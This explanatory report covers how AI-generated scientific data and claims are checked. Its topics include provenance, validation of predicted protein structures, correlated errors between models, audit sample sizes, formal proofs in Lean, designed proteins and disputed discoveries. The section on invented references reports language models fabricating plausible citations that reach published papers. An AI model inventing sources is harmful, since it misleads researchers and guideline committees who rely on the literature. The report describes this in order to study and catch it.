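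People's time probably costs more than storage. Submitters have to fill in the fields, and curators have to maintain the links as records merge or disappear. Pop and colleagues want funders to pay for this work and to require plans for managing computed data, including confidence estimates and the versions of software and data. They also want records of which studies used which version of a dataset, so that researchers can revisit their findings after a correction. They knew of no practical attempt to keep such records.

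The extra work seems most worthwhile for labels that other databases will copy, since one early mistake can reach thousands of proteins. A structure that illustrates a single paper needs less, since its sequence, software version and settings may be enough to reproduce it. But even a complete record helps only if the databases that copy the label also copy its history. The NCATS Translator, a US project that combines biomedical databases, imports Gene Ontology annotations. Its *GO Annotations (GOA) Reference Ingest Guide* lists using the With/From column to show the provenance of IBA and IEA annotations as something to consider for the future.

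## How can predicted data be checked?

A provenance record can show that a program predicted a value, but not whether the value is right. That requires other evidence, and each kind of check tests something different.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the predicted property | Whether the prediction is right under the conditions tested | The protein's role in the living cell |
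| Compare it with evidence the model did not use | Whether an independent source supports it | Details that the other evidence doesn't cover |
| Compare it with known facts | That the prediction is impossible or unlikely | Wrong predictions that happen to fit |
| Test its physical plausibility | That the structure can't be right as it stands | Wrong structures with normal geometry |
| Give the model false inputs | Whether its output depends on the right things | Whether any particular prediction is right |

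### What each check can show

Direct measurement is the strongest check, but an experiment tests only what it was designed to test. The *E. coli* protein YciO showed the predicted activity in a laboratory test, even though another protein does that job in the cell. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues therefore recommend combining biochemical tests with evidence about a protein's context, such as which genes are near its own.

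Cheaper experiments can check part of a prediction. Varadi, Tsenkov and Velankar (2023) of EMBL-EBI, which helps run AlphaFold DB, write in *Challenges in bridging the gap between protein structure prediction and functional interpretation* that predicted structures "are not validated and cannot be considered the ground truth". They suggest comparing predicted complexes with data from small-angle scattering, which gives the overall shape, and cross-linking, which shows which residues are close together. Either method can expose a wrong arrangement of chains but can't confirm the position of every atom.

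Evidence that the model never used can also be convincing support for a prediction. Rennie and Oliver describe a contact between two proteins, USP1 and FANCD2. Researchers had replaced residues in a disordered region one at a time to find which ones the contact depended on. AlphaFold later predicted a structure in which the two most critical residues fit neatly against the other protein. AlphaFold's inputs did not include those experiments, so the match is independent support for the prediction. Cryo-EM maps then provided further support.

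*Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors* (2024) states the general rule that a check should not use a property that researchers optimised when building the structure. For example, modelling software pushes bond lengths towards ideal values, so good bond lengths are weak evidence that a structure is right.

That study used AlphaFold 2 to check experimental structures for register errors, in which the path of the chain is right but the residues are shifted along it. It found likely errors in 2,954 of 16,662 structures with limited resolution. Of the 403 likely errors that could be checked against a higher-resolution crystal structure of the same protein, 350 (87%) were absent from that structure. Correcting the errors also improved the local fit to the experimental data in about 80% of cases. The evidence isn't fully independent, because AlphaFold had trained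 on many of these structures. AlphaFold can also be wrong. For one tick protein, two crystal structures and two magnetic resonance structures agreed with each other but not with AlphaFold.

Known facts are more useful for ruling out predictions than for confirming them. Checking against them exposed many of DeepECtransformer's mistakes, such as the mycothiol synthase label. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues want developers to test for such logical failures whenever they evaluate a model. But a missing pathway doesn't always disprove a prediction. Biologists often know the other genes in a pathway only from predicted labels, so a step that seems to be missing may just be unlabelled.

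Physical plausibility is a weaker test. In the register study, the faulty stretches had only slightly more geometric problems than random stretches, so a geometry check would have missed many of them.

Researchers can test the model itself by giving it false inputs. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) examined four programs that predict the structure of a protein with a small molecule bound to it. In CDK2, a protein that binds the cell's energy carrier, ATP, they first replaced every residue in the binding site with glycine, which has no side chain to hold the ATP. All four programs, including AlphaFold 3, still placed ATP in the site. When the researchers instead used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the site, two programs still placed ATP entirely inside it. Three of the four also kept a drug in a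 ruined site on the protein MEK1, and that protein-drug complex was not in their training data.

Masters and colleagues repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. When the site was intact, 78% of predictions with a confidence score above 80 placed the molecule correctly. After the researchers disrupted the site, 42% to 52% still placed the molecule there. Nobody made the altered proteins, and some might still bind the molecule weakly, but it is hard to believe that so many would.

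A model can fail this test and still be useful. *Discovery of Covalent Ligands with AlphaFold3* reports a similar insensitivity but describes AlphaFold 3 as useful for separating likely binders from unlikely ones. The model was not suitable for predicting which of several related proteins a molecule would preferentially bind.

### When two models agree

Researchers who have no measurement to check a prediction against sometimes run a second model instead. Suppose two models each get 80% of yes-or-no labels right. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so a label they agree on has a 94% chance of being right. If the models were trained on the same database and repeat its errors, so that both are wrong 15% of the time, a label they agree on has only an 83% chance of being right, barely better than one model alone.

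The four programs that left ATP in a ruined binding site all failed in the same way. Researchers have more data on shared errors in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from different companies share confident errors, though the sample was too small to be sure.

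These tests used exam questions, and the evidence for scientific models is less direct. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared how models of molecules, materials and proteins represent their inputs internally. On familiar inputs, the good models had similar representations. On structures very different from the training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. Agreement between models may therefore be the weakest evidence of accuracy in unfamiliar cases, which are the ones researchers most need to check.

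Agreement between predictions can still help to rank them. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* reports that the best methods for judging predicted structures generally compare each one with other predictions of the same protein. *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins* found that confidence scores were low where different programs disagreed, so disagreement is a good warning sign. But the best-ranked prediction can be wrong, and a second model adds more if it uses different information, such as neighbouring genes instead of the protein's sequence.

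### How many checks are enough?

Checking a random sample shows how reliable a whole collection is. If a share p of the items is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 60 checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

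Applying the rule can shorten a list of candidates considerably. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* looked for RNA features that occur in liver cancer but not in normal tissue. Many candidates were rare even in tumours, so their absence from a small set of normal samples was weak evidence that normal tissue lacks them. Of 981 candidates, the rule left 8 with well-supported absence by one criterion and 25 by another.

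Estimating an error rate takes more checks than setting a limit on it. To get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a researcher needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

An error rate of 50% requires the most checks, 385, while a rate near 10% requires only 139. Once a collection is large, its size hardly affects the number of checks needed, so 385 random checks are enough for ten thousand predictions or 241 million. A list of 453 predictions would need about 210 checks.

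Kim and colleagues tested only three of DeepECtransformer's *E. coli* predictions in the laboratory, and all three succeeded. Even if the team had drawn them at random from the 453 predictions that experts later reviewed, three successes would have been compatible with an accuracy as low as 37%, because at that accuracy three random tests would all succeed about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). By coincidence, the reviewers also judged 37% of the 453 predictions correct. The team actually chose from proteins that were likely to dissolve well, so the three results are even weaker evidence about the other predictions.

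Drug discovery offers evidence on how many predictions need to be checked. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), a program ranked 1.7 billion molecules by how well they should fit an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The researchers tested 1,521 of them in the laboratory, then looked at what smaller samples would have shown. The share of successful molecules stabilized only after several hundred tests, but most such studies test a few dozen. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* says that its own screen, with 34 molecules tested, was too small for a firm comparison.

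### Where to check first

An audit is more useful if it measures the error rate separately for each confidence band. For example, curators of a database with 10,000 predicted labels could check 100 random labels in each band.

| Confidence | Labels | Errors in 100 checks | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 2 | 160 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 20 | 300 |
| Low | 500 | 60 | 300 |

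The estimated total is 760 wrong labels, or 7.6%. Pooling the 300 checks would give 27%, because low-confidence labels make up a third of the checks but only 5% of the database. The separate rate for each confidence band also helps users decide which labels are accurate enough for their purpose. Both drug discovery studies found that molecules with better scores succeeded more often, so bands can be informative.

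Checking only the low band, where errors are easiest to find, would miss errors in the high band, which users are most likely to trust. Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara (2025) point out in *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* that poorly modelled regions sometimes get high confidence. The high band also contributes most of the uncertainty in this example. Two errors in 100 checks are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.2% to 7%, or 20 to 560 wrong labels.

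Curators who want to prevent damage should first check the items that many others depend on. Suppose an annotation rule produces 13,000 labels and has a 1% chance of being wrong, which would make all of them wrong. The expected number of wrong labels is 130, compared with 0.5 for a single label that has a 50% chance of being wrong and that nobody has copied. Curators should therefore check the rule before the single label, even though the rule is probably right.

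Such targeted checks can't measure the overall error rate, because the curators didn't choose the items at random. A database also needs a random sample of items to be checked, which can then serve as the gold-standard sample for correcting statistical estimates.

### How strong a check does each use need?

Predictions used to choose an experiment need the least checking beforehand, because the experiment will test them. If one molecule in a thousand works and a program can produce a list where one in ten does, the list is very useful even though 90% of it is wrong. Leaving a molecule out is riskier because nobody tests the ones the program rejects, so it is worth including a few of those in the experiment.

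A published claim needs independent evidence for the particular feature it depends on. If a paper says that a certain residue holds a drug in place, researchers could change that residue and see whether the drug still binds. Without independent evidence, the paper should call the contact "predicted", even if the protein as a whole has a high average score.

Treatment decisions need the strictest rules, and medical genetics has had rules for predictions since 2015. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* quotes the US guideline, under which laboratories should count predictions as supporting evidence only if all the programs tested agree, and otherwise ignore them. According to *Clinical likelihood ratios and balanced accuracy for 44 in silico tools*, supporting evidence only doubles the odds that a variant causes disease, which would raise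 a 10% chance to about 18%.

Laboratories choose which programs to run under this rule, so two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same variant. Programs may also agree only because they share inputs. Newer recommendations calibrate each program on variants whose effects are already classified and give the best programs more weight, though still not enough to classify a variant on their own.

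Calibration can also show that a predictor needs stricter cut-offs than its developers recommended. *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants* notes that AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's predictor, can provide strong evidence only at such stricter cut-offs. *Calibration of in-frame indel variant effect predictors for clinical variant classification* examined predictors for small insertions and deletions and found that none met the standard previously recommended for predictors of single amino-acid changes. The paper advises laboratories to choose one predictor before scoring a variant, which stops them from picking the result they prefer.

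The quality of the reference labels limits all of these checks. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants* acknowledges that its results measure agreement with ClinVar, not accuracy.

### Who should do what?

| Role | What to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Producer of predictions | Report uncertainty, test the model on false inputs, and audit a random sample | Computing time and laboratory work |
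| Database | Keep scores and inputs with each prediction, run automatic checks, and review influential items first | Curators' time |
| Author who reuses a prediction | Test the feature that the claim depends on, and publish the scores, files and methods | Extra experiments for important claims |
| Referee | Ask how many predictions the authors checked, how they chose them, and whether the check was independent | Time, and sometimes a delay to the paper |
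| Reader | Find out whether the value is predicted, and look up the score for the relevant part | Usually a few minutes |

Producers of predicted data often leave out information that others need to check it. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* reviewed 59 studies that trained models on labelled data. Only one reported calibration, eight gave confidence intervals, and none evaluated its model prospectively, meaning on cases collected after the study began.

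*DOME Registry* (Attafi, Clementel and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy already in use, a public database where developers answer standard questions about their data, training, model and evaluation. Journals can ask for the answers when authors submit a paper, and referees can read them through a private link. The registry's score is the share of questions with a valid answer, so a bad model with a complete description can score well. No one seems to have measured whether the registry leads to better models.

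For databases, Pop and colleagues warn that manual checks are becoming impractical and that automatic checks are often limited to those that run quickly. They recommend more training, research on how errors spread, better provenance, funding for maintenance, and regular measurements of progress. They say the groups running the main databases already largely support these proposals. Varadi and colleagues say data providers should also teach users what predictions can't show. They describe a working service, the 3D-Beacons Network, which provides structures from several databases in a standard way, along with their quality scores.

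Rennie and Oliver advise authors to check whether repeated predictions match, look for implausible chemistry, and test mutations suggested by the structure. Mutation tests are the strongest check, as the USP1 example shows, while matching predictions show only that the program is consistent. *High-resolution protein modeling through Cryo-EM and AI* also recommends partial measurements such as cross-linking. Researchers already use all of these methods, but requiring them as standard for publication is still a proposal.

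A referee can sometimes find a problem without an experiment. For YciO, asking which *E. coli* protein carries out the reaction would have been enough, because biologists had already identified that protein in 2009. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* proposes a short list of questions for referees of cancer studies, including whether the researchers tested the model under realistic conditions.

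Readers can rarely test a prediction themselves, but they can decide how much to rely on it.

### Is this much checking practical?

Laboratories can't test hundreds of millions of predictions, and requiring them to would hold back many useful ones. An audit needs to test only a sample, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the collection. Software can also run consistency and plausibility checks on every entry.

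But even a modest audit can be expensive. Only 65 of Rembeza and Engqvist's 122 synthetic genes produced a protein that they could test. At that rate, getting 385 results would take more than 700 genes. The proteins that failed to dissolve might also have a different error rate from those tested. One audit of a whole database, or one for each of a few confidence bands, may be affordable, but a separate audit for each of BRENDA's more than 8,000 enzyme classes is not.

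Checking also doesn't have to delay the release of predictions. A database can publish them right away, label them as unchecked, and add error rates once they are available. Someone looking for an idea to test can use the predictions immediately, and the work of further checking falls mainly on people who want to make stronger claims.

An audit can't show which individual predictions are wrong. If 95% of the predictions in a collection are right, a researcher who picks one protein at random still has a one in twenty chance of starting from a wrong prediction. It makes sense to test the prediction before spending a year on that protein.

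## How are scientific claims made by AI being verified?

Besides predicting single values, AI systems now produce whole scientific claims, such as a theorem, a new protein or a literature review. Checking a claim can take seconds or months, and a successful check may confirm only part of it.

| Claim | Usual check | Main cost | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | A proof-checking program | Writing the proof as code, and experts' time to read the statement | Whether the statement says what people meant, and who deserves credit |
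| A designed protein binds its target | A binding test | Laboratory work for each design | Whether it is useful in a living body |
| A group of genes is a new enzyme system | A database search, then experiments | Possibly months of laboratory work | Who found it first |
| A powder is a new compound | X-ray measurements | An expert's analysis | Whether it is useful |
| A cited paper exists | A database search | Seconds, plus manual checks of doubtful cases | Whether the paper supports the claim |

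### Theorems

A computer can completely check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Many recent AI proofs use one called Lean, in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Auditors can also list any steps the author left unproved.

In December 2026, Anthropic released a Lean proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a Spanish blog post, explains the background. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation T of complex vectors has at least one nonzero vector v that it only multiplies by a number:

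T v = λ v

If a transformation keeps every point of a line through the origin on that line, the line is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians use invariant subspaces to break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. They wanted to know whether this is always possible in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. Specifically, they wanted to know whether every transformation that stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude model constructed a transformation that has no such subspace.

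A closed subspace contains the limits of its own convergent sequences. Without the word "closed", the theorem would be false, because for any nonzero vector x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form an invariant subspace that is never the whole space.

Go Check Yourself, a small website that audits such proofs, tested this point in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). When the auditors removed the condition from the formal statement, the proof no longer compiled. They also confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so another one there would not have been new.

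Lean's kernel can have bugs, and developers fixed a serious one in 2026. The auditors therefore ran the proof through three separately written kernels, all of which accepted it. As a control, they gave one kernel a copy with an axiom missing, and it rejected the copy. The result also contradicts two preprints from 2023, which claimed that every such transformation has a closed invariant subspace. Mathematicians can conclude that both preprints are wrong without first finding the mistakes in them.

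### What a proof checker leaves to people

A kernel can't tell whether a formal theorem says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, an error that is easy to miss. Lean would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of it without any warning that it is the wrong theorem.

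A Lean expert can spot the zero quickly, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind its statement, and hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false. That argument is weaker for an open problem, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

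Code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, but readers could wrongly assume that any paper released with Lean code had been checked in Lean. A sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code.

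The quantum Yang–Mills proof shows how much work it can take to check that a formal theorem states the result claimed for it. Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and in October OpenAI announced a formal proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the result in November. In the committee's fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

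A formal proof may also differ from the written argument it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite. They found that the formal proof, in Lean, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem if the formal statement is right, but it does not verify the written argument. Mathematicians who want to reuse a method from the written argument need to check that method themselves.

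Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. The result covers all possible texts, including very ambiguous ones, so it doesn't rule out reliable translation of ordinary papers.

HumanLean, a system from ETH Zurich, is meant to fix such mismatches by making formal proofs easier for people to read. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that reviewers found no mismatches in nine papers that the team formalised. That is encouraging, but a sample of nine is still compatible with a mismatch rate of up to about 28%. Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded the organisation that develops Lean, told Cole that misstated problems are serious, but that differences in how a proof is argued matter less if the result holds.

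### Who deserves credit

Proof checkers also can't show where the ideas in a proof came from. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. A similar dispute followed the Navier–Stokes announcement in September. According to Scientific American, the AI used an approach called "forcing", which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI then corrected itself and acknowledged the Spanish researchers' contribution.

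In these cases, experts recognised the earlier work. Recognising it is harder when one company releases hundreds of papers at once and, as Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) notes, lists only itself as the author. A neural network can't usefully list the papers that influenced a proof, for the same reason that it can't list the training examples behind a predicted label. So the people who release the proof have to search the literature, and expert reviewers have to notice anything they missed.

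### What a formal check costs

Machine-checked proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Claude's version has 13 million lines of code and took about six billion tokens, the word fragments a language model produces. To avoid errors in the theorem's statement, Anthropic compared it with the expert-checked version in Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean.

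Repeating the check can still require a large computer. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The invariant subspace proof is far smaller, at fewer than 4,000 lines, and its auditors used a PC.

The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They argue that a result becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and generalised it, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. Their argument is persuasive about understanding but weaker about truth, because a mathematician can safely build on a theorem with a correct statement and a valid formal proof, even if the proof is unreadable. Learning why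 the theorem is true does take human attention, and one mathematician has already written a readable explanation of the invariant subspace construction.

### Designed proteins

Biology has no equivalent of a proof checker. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins meant to bind, or attach, to particular targets, a common first step towards a drug. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

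That is a useful success rate for designs that a laboratory will test anyway. If every design has an independent 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of 20 works is

1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 0.90

The real chance depends on the target, since some are much harder to bind than others. The 11% also doesn't measure what the language model can do alone, because specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

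Binding is also only a first step, because a drug must reach the target in the body, have the intended effect there and avoid harmful side effects.

The design work can be expensive too. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target on computing in the company's own protein-design project. The company has since made the software faster and is co-sponsoring a competition that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs. Funding tests along with designs is a good model for other fields, because most designs would probably go untested otherwise.

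### A CRISPR-like system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes.

Other biologists can easily check part of this claim by searching the same databases for the same genes. That search can't tell them the system's function, which was still unknown in early October. The resemblance to CRISPR is a reason to test whether the enzymes cut DNA. But as with YciO, a positive result in a test tube would not establish what they do in the bacterium.

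The claim to have found it first is also disputed. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

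*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If so, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the search by either route. The reply doesn't settle how much people guided the agents. The best evidence of that would be a complete log of the search, including people's instructions. The Copenhagen team may deserve credit for finding the system first even if Claude found it independently.

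### Predicted crystals and a robot laboratory

Materials scientists had a similar dispute over two papers that *Nature* published in November 2023. In the first, Google DeepMind used its GNoME program to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. A crystal is considered stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. The researchers reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

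The second paper introduced A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the A-Lab products one by one and concluded that none was a new material. They found the automatic X-ray analysis unreliable and thought that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known materials with a disordered structure. For example, a program may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, fixed positions, when in the real powder the metals share those positions at random. Chemists may have known that disordered version for years.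 The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so a program may identify the disordered material as the predicted one and report a success.

*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) reviewed the GNoME predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. It noted that many of the predicted compounds contained scarce radioactive elements. The energy calculations may still be right, but a stable crystal has little value as a discovery if nobody could practically make or use it.

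Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He was defending the method more than the identification of each compound, so the A-Lab paper is stronger evidence that robots can carry out syntheses than that they made new materials. Google DeepMind said it stood by the GNoME paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that others had made. Those materials are good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but they don't show how many of the rest are, because chemists had not chosen them at random from GNoME's list.

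### Invented references

Language models sometimes invent references, and some of these end up in published papers. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write six literature reviews. Nearly 20% of the 176 references did not exist, and 45% of the others contained errors. Invented references often combine real authors, a real journal and a plausible title. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found one through a Google Scholar notification that a dental journal had cited his work. The reference's title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the journal and identifier were wrong.

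The two largest counts use different methods and give quite different rates.

| | *The Lancet* audit | *Nature* analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | More than 4,000 publications from 2025, in all fields |
| Method | Search for each title in four databases | AI screening, then manual checks of the 100 most suspicious publications |
| Affected papers found | 2,810 (0.1%) | 65 (1.6%) |

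The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes the *Lancet* audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. The rate was about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. This timing fits the spread of chatbots, given the months between submission and publication. But the researchers don't rule out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, which sell authorship of fake papers.

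The different dates explain only part of the gap between the counts. Even at the end of 2025, the *Lancet* rate was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, so at most about 0.5% of papers were affected. The audit also counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from all four databases. One of them, Google Scholar, creates entries for some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. An invented paper can therefore get an entry because someone cited it, and the audit would then miss it.

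The *Nature* figure comes from a much smaller sample. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate it to more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 86,000 to 141,000. The sample came from five large publishers, which have more resources for checking references than small ones do, and reporters checked only the 100 most suspicious publications. Both facts suggest that the true number is higher.

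Of those 100 publications, 22 had genuine references, and the reporters could not decide about 13 more, so between 22% and 35% of even the most suspicious cases were false alarms. Unusual formatting, missing identifiers, and articles in regional journals that databases don't cover can all cause false alarms. Authors who cite research in languages other than English may be especially likely to be falsely accused if a journal rejects papers automatically.

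Software can do most of the citation checking if a person makes the final decision. Before a 2026 machine-learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for manual checking. At two minutes each, checking the flagged citations would take 300 hours, compared with more than 23,000 hours for the full set. Screening seems to work best before publication. Another company, Grounded AI, says its tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them.

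Invented references tend to stay in the literature once they are published. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The rate of fabrication was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because the committees that write clinical guidelines often rely on reviews. A committee that reads only the review could count an invented trial as evidence for a treatment, but it would notice that the trial is missing if it looked up the original trials.

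Checking that a cited paper exists doesn't show whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Greenberg traced a claim about muscle disease through a network of citations. All the references were real, but the claim still gained more authority than the experiments justified.

### Can checking keep pace?

As AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing, according to *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). For the paper, Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. A longer backlog isn't necessarily harmful, since scientists have always had more ideas than they could test, but it makes choosing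 which ones to test more important.

The preprint server arXiv has a similar problem. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls a stopgap. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). The cap doesn't limit how many people submit. arXiv's moderators only screen papers, so even a lower total would not mean that anyone had checked the results.

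OpenAI's October release shows how much longer it can take to check AI-generated mathematics than to produce it. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, or about 2,200 hours for 722 papers. If each paper took a referee a 40-hour week, one person would need about 14 years to read them all. With formal proofs, the referee could read only the statements and the essential definitions, but most of the papers came without formal proof code.

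Journals could move some of this work to authors by asking for a formal proof when AI wrote the argument, and for a working link to every reference. Both are becoming easy for authors who already use AI. Experimental claims cannot be checked this way. AI agents found the CRISPR-like system in 21 hours, but biologists will have to make the enzymes and test them to find out what it does.
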